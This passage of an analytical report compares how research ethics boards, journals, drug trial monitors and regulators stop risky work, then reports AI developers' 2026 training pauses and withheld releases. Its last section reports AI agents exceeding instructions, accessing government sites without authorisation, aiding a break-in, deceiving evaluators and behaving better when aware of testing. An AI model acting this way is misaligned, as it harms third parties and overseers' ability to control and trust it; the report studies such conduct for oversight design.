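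In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March, the American panel read revised versions and reversed its advice. It backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

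The panel had respectable reasons for changing its mind. The revised papers made the risks clearer, and Fouchier explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Members also heard more about how the findings could help bird flu monitoring. Timing was another reason. Officials had found no workable way to share the missing details only with scientists who needed them, so the panel had to choose between publishing everything and suppressing work that many people already knew about. Panel member Michael Osterholm complained in a letter that the March meeting had been arranged to favour publication, which the NIH denied.

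This case is weak evidence of escalation of commitment, because the reviewers had not done the research and the facts they were considering changed. It is better evidence that a late reviewer can prevent little. The viruses already existed, so refusing publication could not remove the risk of a laboratory accident. METR makes the same point about trained AI models.

The US government responded by moving review earlier. On 29 March 2012, while the panel was meeting, it told agencies to check the biological research they funded or were considering funding for experiments that someone could easily misuse. In February 2013 the health department added a special review for proposals to make H5N1 spread between mammals, so that officials considered before the experiment the questions that journals had been left to ask afterward. The department would fund a proposal only if officials were satisfied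 on seven points, including that no safer method could answer the question and that the researchers would be able to share the results widely.

Moving the review left its standard unsettled. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for certain experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a department-level review before funding. The funding agency had to refer projects for that review, which had covered only a handful by early 2023.

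In May 2024 the White House science office published a broader policy. Researchers would have to identify risky work when they proposed it, their institutions would check their assessments, and the funding department would have to approve the riskiest projects. Scientists would also have to keep watching for results that made a project more dangerous than expected, which a review at the funding stage can't catch. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more able to spread, and gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The deadline passed without a new policy.

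The order covered projects already under way as well as new proposals. A funder can evidently stop research it has partly paid for, especially when the people giving the order did not approve the grants.

### Ethics review as a condition of AI funding

At Stanford University, Bernstein and colleagues applied the same idea to AI research. Their Ethics and Society Review considers harm to society instead of harm to participants, and a large AI institute at the university releases grant money only after a project completes the review. They tied the review to funding because researchers often seek grants, whereas they can do most AI work without going through an ethics board.

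Applicants submit a statement with their proposal that describes the main risks to society and how they will design the project to reduce them. The institute first selects, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel discusses the most worrying cases. It may pass a project with comments or ask the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. It can also recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

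At first, applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the panel began requiring them to say what they would do about it. Statements written before a study begins can therefore be as defensive as later ones, but at that stage the panel can still ask for a different design.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond, and eventually supported every proposal. Of the 35 small projects, 26 received comments about a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the small projects, and 23 replied. About 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design. Among those the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67 per cent, but that was only four of six people.

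In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, four people named a specific change the review had led to. One engineering team, whose project involved buildings and well-being, was considering making privacy its main research question. Another researcher changed how their team worked with local experts. Six more had barely started their projects and expected the review to shape their work. Five said the review had changed nothing, though one of them said it might have if the team had not already collected its data, because the panel's concerns were about data collection.

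That last case illustrates why timing matters, because the criticism may have been good but came too late for the researcher to use. It also shows that funding review can happen after the work has started, since academics often apply for money to continue existing projects.

These results are self-reported, and researchers who have just received a grant may be polite about the process that released it. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand, and a few participants said they had applied partly because of the ethics review. Those participants may have been more willing than most to change their plans.

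Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that, by November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. In one project, researchers planned a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor its use, but the panel wanted more. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel, which developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

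If safeguards still fall short, the panel explains to the researchers why it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits and informs the funder. It does not report how often this happens. The grants average roughly $400,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a final training run for a frontier model. An academic team may also change its plans more readily than a company with competitors and a launch date. The Stanford panel has leverage because someone else funds the research. A developer that pays for its own training has no outside funder that could withhold money, unless investors or cloud suppliers take on that role.

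The European Union has used a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the EU's research programme required an ethics review of every proposal it considered funding. Applicants filled in a checklist, independent experts screened the proposals that raised concerns, and serious or complex cases received a fuller assessment.

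AI conferences have tried reviewing ethics after the research is done. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has required authors to discuss the ethical effects of their work when they submit a paper. Bernstein and colleagues think this is worthwhile but comes too late to affect the research, because the authors have already chosen their data, model and evaluation methods. A conference reviewer can ask for a more candid discussion or reject the paper, but neither changes the model, and the authors can usually post the paper online anyway. However, conference requirements reach researchers whom no funder reviews, and authors know far more about their system by the time they submit. Nobody has directly compared the two approaches by assigning similar projects to one or the other.

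### Accepting a study before anyone knows its results

Scientific journals offer firmer numbers on the effects of early review. A journal normally decides whether to publish a study after seeing its results, and editors tend to prefer studies that support their hypothesis. Researchers know this, so they may leave failed studies unpublished or try different analyses until one supports their hypothesis. With a Registered Report, before the results are known, reviewers assess the question and methods and the journal commits to publishing the study.

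Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and in only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. They suggest that early acceptance plausibly reduced both the selective publication of successes and the number of false positives.

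Self-selection is a rival explanation, because the researchers chose which format to use. Since the journal will publish a negative result, people might choose a Registered Report when they doubt a hypothesis, for instance when they want to check someone else's surprising finding. If so, the Registered Reports would have had fewer positive results even without early acceptance.

Self-selection could explain a good part of the gap, but it can't easily explain the 96 per cent. Suppose that half of all hypotheses are true, that a study detects a true effect 80 per cent of the time, and that it wrongly reports an effect in 5 per cent of the other cases. The share of positive results would then be

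0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5 per cent,

which happens to be close to the figure for Registered Reports. Now suppose that researchers who write ordinary papers choose their hypotheses so well that every one is true. They would still get positive results only 80 per cent of the time. To reach 96 per cent honestly, they would need to be right every time and also run studies that almost never miss an effect. It is much more likely that many negative results went unpublished or that researchers turned them into positive ones.

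O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether Registered Reports reduce bias as intended, and built a database that pairs them with closely matched ordinary papers. Matching accounts for some kinds of self-selection, such as differences between fields, but it can't fully account for how confident the researchers were before they began, which papers seldom record.

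Early acceptance by journals addresses a different part of the problem from the Stanford review, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how a study will turn out. If it works, it does so because the result can no longer sway the reviewers and the researchers have less to gain from making it look better. The same reasoning favours committing to an AI model's release criteria before training. Any study of whether this helps would also face self-selection, because the companies that volunteered to commit would probably be more cautious to start with.

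## Drug development: trials in phases and the difficulty of ending a project

An ethics board approves one study at a time, but a new drug has to get through a series of studies, each usually larger and more expensive than the last. After each one, somebody must decide whether to go on. Most drugs fail along the way, so drug companies have far more practice at stopping than AI developers do, and researchers have much better figures on when drug companies stop.

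### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Drug development starts with tests on cells and animals. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that companies typically test thousands of compounds to find one worth trying in people. At this stage the company decides for itself which compounds to drop. Before it can give a new drug to anyone in the United States, it must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to block the trial. An ethics board must also approve the study plan before the trial begins.

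*Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the three phases of trials in people that follow. In Phase 1, researchers generally give increasing doses to a small number of healthy volunteers, mainly to find out whether the drug is safe. In Phase 2, they run small trials in patients to find out whether the drug works and at what dose. In Phase 3, they test the chosen dose in larger groups. If the results are good, the company applies for approval, in an application that can exceed 100,000 pages. The regulator decides whether to allow the drug, for which illnesses, at what dose and with what warnings.

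The table shows how many drugs fail at each point. The rates for the three phases and for approval come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | People exposed | Who can stop the drug | Share that fails | Left of 100 that began Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | None | The company | Nearly all compounds | – |
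| Phase 1 | A few volunteers | Company, regulator, ethics board | 53% | 47 |
| Phase 2 | Small groups of patients | The same | 72% | 13 |
| Phase 3 | Often thousands of patients | The same, usually advised by a monitoring board | 45% | 7.2 |
| Application for approval | Nobody new | Regulator, company | 8% | 6.7 |
| On the market | Everyone who takes it | Regulator, company | About 3 to 4% withdrawn | – |

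About 87 of every 100 drugs never reach Phase 3. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates of overall success range from under 7 to over 25 per cent, partly because researchers count in different ways. The success rate has fallen from 10.4 per cent in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that the rate has held steady more recently, but development has slowed. The median time in clinical development reached ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026).

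Estimates of the cost of developing one new drug range from $318 million to $2.8 billion, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes around three-quarters of the total to candidates that fail, and describes failures in Phases 2 and 3 as particularly costly. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of $670.8 million for the three phases together, including failed programmes and the cost of capital.

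By the time the regulator considers approval, the company has paid for all the trials, and 92 per cent of applications eventually succeed. That could be because reviewers are reluctant to refuse a drug so late, or because the earlier phases have already removed most of the bad drugs and even strict reviewers approve most of the rest. The approval rate alone can't show which. The rate also depends on what one counts. Cohen and colleagues quote an older estimate that the FDA approves only about 60 per cent of the applications it receives each year.

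Some dangers appear only after approval. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2 per cent of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, and cites an American study that found 2.9 per cent (16 of 548). Withdrawal can be slow even when a regulator has planned for it. The FDA grants some drugs accelerated approval on early evidence, on condition that the company carries out further studies. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, revoking approval when those studies failed was a lengthy process until Congress simplified it in December 2022.

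### Why weak candidates survive

Companies also make poor decisions about which drugs to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared large, established companies with small ones that had never successfully developed a drug. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase 1 to Phase 2, but their Phase 2 results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase 3 or win approval.

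Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to abandon it, even when doing so would benefit shareholders. Managers at small companies, unlike those at large ones, may have no other drug to move to. Worse drugs could explain the small companies' later failures, but not why they dropped fewer drugs after Phase 1, since a company with worse drugs ought to drop more.

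The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves. This is evidence against the idea that small companies advanced weak drugs to impress investors and raise money, because those short of cash should then have done it most. It seems more likely that managers with plenty of cash advanced weak drugs because they didn't have to ask anyone for more money.

*A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 American drug projects, can't fully separate companies' bad judgement from differences in their aims. It stresses that companies choose which compounds to advance partly on commercial grounds, such as the profit they expect from the market. A small company that expected a large payoff might reasonably advance a drug with a lower chance of success.

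Large companies also have trouble ending projects. In *Schrödinger’s pipeline and the outsourcing of pharmaceutical innovation* (2020), McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues call the reluctance to end failing projects quickly "progression bias". Several of them had worked on a 2015 article by Peck, Lendrem and colleagues about why drug companies find it hard to end such projects. According to The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*, that article pointed to companies that apply to begin human trials despite unpromising data.

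Progression bias wastes money on the failing drug, and it also delays the good ones waiting behind it. Suppose a company can develop only one drug at a time, one candidate in ten works, and full development takes six years. On average the company goes through nine failures before its first success. If it takes every failure through all six years, the first success arrives after

9 × 6 + 6 = 60 years.

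Finishing the successful drug a year faster would reduce this only to 59, while ending each failure after two years would reduce it to 24. Real companies develop many drugs at once, but the same problem arises whenever failing projects use staff and money that others need. McMeekin and colleagues say this is roughly what happened in the 1990s, when companies halved their development times and their research became less productive. *Torching the Haystack* (2013) reached a similar conclusion using a model based on cost and risk data from drug companies. In the model, ending failures quickly reduced both the expected cost and the expected time to market.

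Ending projects early is less attractive if the early tests are inaccurate. If the tests wrongly eliminated half of the good drugs, only one candidate in twenty would get through, and the company would have to wait 19 × 2 + 6 = 44 years. That is still better than 60 years, but much of the gain is lost. An AI developer considering an early review has to make the same comparison. The comparison is harder for AI because nobody knows how often a forecast made before training would lead to the rejection of a harmless model.

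Drug companies tried to avoid progression bias by leaving more early research to small firms and buying the successful ones. McMeekin and colleagues doubt that this helps, because a start-up with a single drug is likely to be more biased, and owners who hope to sell the company gain by playing down the drug's risks. Their argument is about incentives, and the article has no new data on how often this happens, but the argument fits what Guedj and Scharfstein found.

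### AstraZeneca changes how it decides

AstraZeneca had this problem and published figures on it in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014), which reviewed its conventional, small-molecule drug projects from 2005 to 2010. Compared with the industry average, the company had been bringing more compounds into late-stage development, where they failed at a higher rate, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018).

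In 2011 the company introduced its 5R framework, under which it judged projects on whether they had the right target in the body, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. According to Cytel, a company that designs clinical trials, project teams also estimated before and during early studies how likely a study was to lead to a decision to continue, and could stop one that looked futile.

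The share of AstraZeneca's drug candidates that completed Phase 3 rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018), which reports a paper by Morgan and colleagues.

The increase should not be credited entirely to the 5R framework. AstraZeneca's own staff wrote the evaluation, according to The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018). The company also introduced the framework after an unusually bad period, when some improvement was likely anyway. Pfizer and Lilly also reported productivity gains, according to IQVIA's *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, so something other than the framework may have helped all three. But the industry's overall success rate was falling around this time, so AstraZeneca was not just following a general trend.

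The company also cut its portfolio from 287 programmes to 76, Cytel reports, and reduced the share of back-ups (alternative versions of a drug already in development) from 28 per cent to under 7. Since a back-up usually goes forward only if the main version fails, removing back-ups raises the success rate without producing more drugs. More generally, a company with 4 successes from 100 projects could raise its rate to 19 per cent by running 21 projects and still getting 4. This may be what a good stopping rule achieves, and it would save a great deal of money, but patients would get no more new drugs. BioCentury adds that the figures cover well-understood targets and conventional types of drug, so they don't show whether the framework works for unfamiliar biology.

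AstraZeneca's experience suggests that managers can learn to end projects earlier when the company makes this part of their job, which is encouraging for safety review. But ending weak projects was in AstraZeneca's commercial interest, and an AI developer may have no such interest in ending a dangerous one.

### Deciding in advance when to stop a trial

A large Phase 3 trial can run for years, and patients may be harmed during that time. The company therefore usually appoints a data monitoring board, a group of outside experts who see the results as they accumulate. The people running the trial normally don't see which treatment is doing better. The board can recommend that the company stop the trial if the drug is harmful, if it works so well that withholding it would be wrong, or if it has little chance of working.

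The board's decision is difficult because early results fluctuate. Suppose half the patients in a trial take a new drug and half a standard one, and 100 have died so far. If the new drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely to fall in either group, but chance alone will produce a split of 60 to 40 or wider about 6 per cent of the time. The more often the board looks, the more likely it is to see a misleading gap. If it looks five times at even intervals and applies the usual 5 per cent significance threshold each time, it will wrongly conclude that the drugs differ in about 14 per cent of trials where they are equally good.

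Statisticians deal with this by setting a stopping boundary before the trial begins. One simple version for five looks is to stop if the gap in deaths between the groups is greater than

2.41 × √n,

where n is the total number of deaths so far. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at about 5 per cent. At 100 deaths the gap must exceed 24.1, so a split of 60 to 40 is not enough and one of 63 to 37 is. More looks require a larger multiplier. Many trials use a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes later, and some require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

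The boundary is usually a guide, and the board still uses its judgement. But because everyone agreed on it before there were any results, the company can't easily argue afterwards that a worrying gap is too small to matter. The boundary also protects the company from a nervous board that would stop the trial of a good drug over bad results that were due to chance.

### Torcetrapib

In December 2006, a monitoring board stopped torcetrapib, one of the most valuable drugs in development. The drug raised levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and Pfizer hoped it would prevent heart attacks. The company was spending about $800 million to develop it, the Associated Press reported (Agovino, *Pfizer ends cholesterol drug trials*). In the main trial, about 7,500 patients took torcetrapib with Lipitor, Pfizer's best-selling cholesterol drug, and about as many took Lipitor alone. Pfizer planned to run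 the trial until 2009. It had hired independent scientists for the monitoring board, and they reviewed the data every month, according to a news report that Global Action on Aging reposted.

*Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (Mail & Guardian, 2006) reports the board's finding that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on Lipitor alone. With 133 deaths, the five-look boundary above would require a gap of more than 27.8, and the gap was 31. This comparison only illustrates the method, since the board had its own rules and looked at the data more often. If the drug had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap of at least 31 in slightly under 1 per cent of trials.

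Pfizer announced on 2 December that it had heard from the board that day and was stopping every torcetrapib trial. Earlier that week, a Pfizer executive had told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval, according to Patient Care Online's *Mortality Phase III Trial Pulls Plug HDL Booster*. Pfizer badly needed the drug. The Sun Journal reported that expiring patents would cost the company $14 billion in annual sales between 2005 and 2007, and that Lipitor, which brought in $12.2 billion a year, might lose its patent protection by 2010.

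So a company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a project, about as much as a final training run costs, and still stop it immediately. But this decision was relatively easy. A heart drug that kills patients has almost no value, and Pfizer could hardly have expected the FDA to approve it. V in the earlier formula had fallen close to zero, so even a manager who cared only about profit would have stopped. Pfizer also had 242 other research programmes, unlike Guedj and Scharfstein's single-drug companies.

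A better test of Pfizer's willingness to stop came before the trial's results, when a study found that torcetrapib raised blood pressure. That is a dangerous effect in a heart drug, but the benefit from the extra HDL might have outweighed it, and Pfizer went on. The warning was ambiguous enough that Pfizer could still be optimistic, which was no longer possible once the deaths were counted. The head of the trial's steering committee later said the board's findings were surprising in light of earlier studies.

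An earlier review probably could not have settled the matter. The death rate was about 1.1 per cent in one group and 0.7 per cent in the other, a difference of one patient in about 240. In a trial with 500 patients in each group, the same rates would have produced about five deaths against three, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Some dangers show up only in a large and expensive test, which a developer has to pay for before it can learn about them.

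### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA spends nothing on developing the drugs it reviews, so a company's sunk costs give the agency no reason of its own to approve them. But it does work to deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide 90 per cent of applications on time. Since 1997, the deadline has been ten months for most drugs and six for priority ones.

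Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction, though he said the FDA's own records contained errors too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected data included 88 drugs approved just before a deadline, of which 15 per cent later left the market or received a "black box", the most serious warning on a label, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few mistakes could change the result noticeably.

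A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such surge before 1992. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

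Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they might both reach the deadline more often and cause more problems later. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and its priority status. They also compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that had taken the FDA a similar time to approve before deadlines existed, and the difference remained. Their evidence from advisory committees suggests that rushing interferes with the last stage of discussion, when officials settle warnings and plans for managing risks. If so, deadline pressure may lead to careless approvals more than it changes refusals into approvals.

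Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drugs, disputed this idea in her reply to the first study. She said the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Two studies by researchers who included FDA staff also provide evidence against Carpenter's reading. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, found that, apart from priority status and an existing black box, the easily measured facts about a review generally did not predict later safety problems. They concluded that reviewers may have had no way to foresee these problems.

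Begosh and colleagues' result is compatible with Carpenter's. The 1992 law set deadlines but also funded more reviewers, so the average review could have stayed as good as before while the hurried ones got worse. Schick and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile with Carpenter's, and it leaves the size of the deadline effect in doubt.

Cohen and colleagues provide some independent support, because they found a similar pattern where no official deadline applied. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6 per cent of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays such as Thanksgiving and Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths, although they did not appear more novel or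 complicated than other drugs. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure, partly because popular drugs attract more of them.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hurry to finish pending reviews before a break, and that they tend to approve because everyone can see the number of approvals immediately, while harm may take years to appear. They estimate that the hurried approvals lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but add that if regulators are normally too cautious, these approvals might still do more good than harm.

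This matters for AI because FDA reviewers have no money in the drugs they review. Moving a review from the developer to an outsider would remove the developer's sunk costs from the decision, but the outsider could still be short of time. Outside testers who get a few days before an announced launch are under more time pressure than the FDA and, unlike the FDA, can't refuse approval.

### Which parts an AI developer could copy

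Because a drug company can't overrule the regulator, it has reason to drop a drug it doesn't expect to win approval. An AI developer mostly reviews its own models, so it can relax its standard when a good model falls short.

Drug trials also differ from AI development in when the evidence arrives. Most Phase 3 spending pays for the test itself, so a company learns about the drug as it spends. An AI developer pays for training to get a product, and most of the evidence about danger comes from much cheaper tests afterwards. The developer could partly copy the phases by training and testing smaller models first, although a small model may lack the dangerous abilities of a large one.

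The number of people exposed to a drug grows in steps. Before Phase 1 nobody has taken it, so it has harmed no one. An AI developer can also release a model to a few customers first, but this controls only the risks that come from customers. A model can do damage from inside the company before any release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The equivalent of permission to begin human trials would therefore have to come before the developer trains the model, or at least before staff begin to use it.

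A dangerous AI model can still be an excellent product, whereas a drug that harms the people who take it usually loses its commercial value, as torcetrapib did.

Monitoring boards may be the easiest part of drug trials to copy. A developer could give outside experts direct access to test results at fixed points during and after training, and agree with them beforehand on which results would lead them to recommend a halt. The stopping rules would be cruder than those in medicine, because the experts could not rely on a count of deaths and tests on a half-trained model may reveal little.

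They would also need to cover repeated testing, which in AI may produce false reassurance as easily as false alarms. Suppose a test misses a dangerous model one time in five, and the developer may adjust the test and rerun it until the model passes. If the attempts are independent, a dangerous model has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries. Attempts on the same model would probably not be fully independent, which would lower the figure, but a rule that fixes the passing score without limiting the number of attempts would still be much weaker than the one-in-five miss rate suggests.

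## What AI developers did when a review or an incident gave reason to stop

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back a model or paused training at least seven times because of safety concerns. One of these halts came before pretraining and others shortly before a planned launch, so they give some idea of how AI developers act on bad news at different stages of development.

| Case | Stage reached | What prompted it | What the company held back | How long |
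|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April | Finished model | Its hacking ability | General release | Safer version released in June |
| OpenAI, July and August | Post-training | Break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, Astra, August | Late development | Internal tests of hacking ability | Release, and work below a new security standard | Release began after 27 days |
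| Anthropic, disclosed 1 September | Post-training | Incidents during safety tests | Riskier reinforcement learning and some tests | Several weeks, and longer for some of it |
| OpenAI, late September | Training | Agents exceeding their instructions | Training of its most advanced models | Until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Weeks before launch | Internal tests of deception and unauthorised actions | Release | Cancelled |
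| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Before pretraining | No particular incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Neither company gave the cost of these models when it announced the halts. Estimates for earlier models put the final training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic had presumably spent at least that on Mythos Preview by April. It also had long-term contracts for compute, but had otherwise spent little beyond experiments and staff time on the model it has now delayed.

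### Limiting a release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but let only selected organisations use it. The company released a safer version in June, and its head of product management told Axios it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

A limited release doesn't waste the money spent on training, because the selected customers can use the model and the company can sell a safer version later. A developer with this option has less reason to ignore a worrying test result than one that must either release the model to everyone or scrap it. But the restriction didn't reduce the risk inside Anthropic, whose staff had already been using the model for weeks.

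OpenAI had a similar problem in August with Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability must have adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

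On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The framework's rule applies once a model reaches that level, so OpenAI acted somewhat earlier than the wording required.

OpenAI does not seem to have considered scrapping Astra. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model, though it was still testing what the model could do. This looks a little like the American government's promise to support the whale hunt before it had studied the effects. But OpenAI may have been confident that it could build good enough safeguards, and its announcement made the release depend on them.

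On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical for hacking and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it began a phased release, initially limited to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI published some evidence that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model until then. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI's other safeguards still had to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. In another test, the models could attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and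 Astra never did.

These figures compare two different models, so they don't show how much safer Astra became during the 27 days. The second result may also overstate the model's safety, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does in real use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6 Astra as already very aware of when it was being tested, sometimes without showing it.

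Astra most resembles the Byron nuclear plant, which got its licence after more checks and some repairs. Neither case shows what would have happened if the fault had been impossible to fix.

### Pausing training after an incident

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped training already under way. The company learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that a problem in OpenAI's training had gone unnoticed for months and was discovered only because of the break-in.

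OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research machines, then let each kind of work resume once it met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Seetharaman reported that the pause covered much of the company's model development. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while it trained models on a smaller scale and tested how they behaved. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

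OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needs about 20 per cent as much compute as the model use it monitors, so some of the cost of the incident is permanent.

OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the break-in, Fortune reported. This may be the clearest case of a developer giving up a trained model, but OpenAI has not publicly named the model. Outsiders don't know what it cost or whether the company planned to sell it, so they can't tell how hard the decision was.

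Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions during safety tests. On 1 September the company disclosed that it had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also stopped outside hacking tests of these models and briefly paused its own. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

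Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Product teams stopped developing new features. The moves had begun in April, so not all of this was a response to the incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This condition set no deadline, but it left OpenAI to decide what safeguards would be enough.

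These pauses show that developers will interrupt expensive work. They reveal much less about whether past spending makes a developer reluctant to stop, because a pause doesn't write off what the developer has spent. Suppose a pause costs D in delay and lowers the chance of serious harm by Δp. If harm would cost the developer L, pausing is worthwhile when

Δp × L > D.

The training cost doesn't appear on either side. If L is $10 billion and a pause would lower the risk by two percentage points, the developer gains from any pause that costs less than $200 million, however much it has already spent. If the total loss to society is $50 billion, the same pause is worth up to $1 billion to society. A developer that counts only its own loss may therefore be willing to pause but still resume too soon.

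### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a late review can stop a release. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, having planned to launch the model in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, points out that the company could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, and Gangwar notes that OpenAI might still release the model later.

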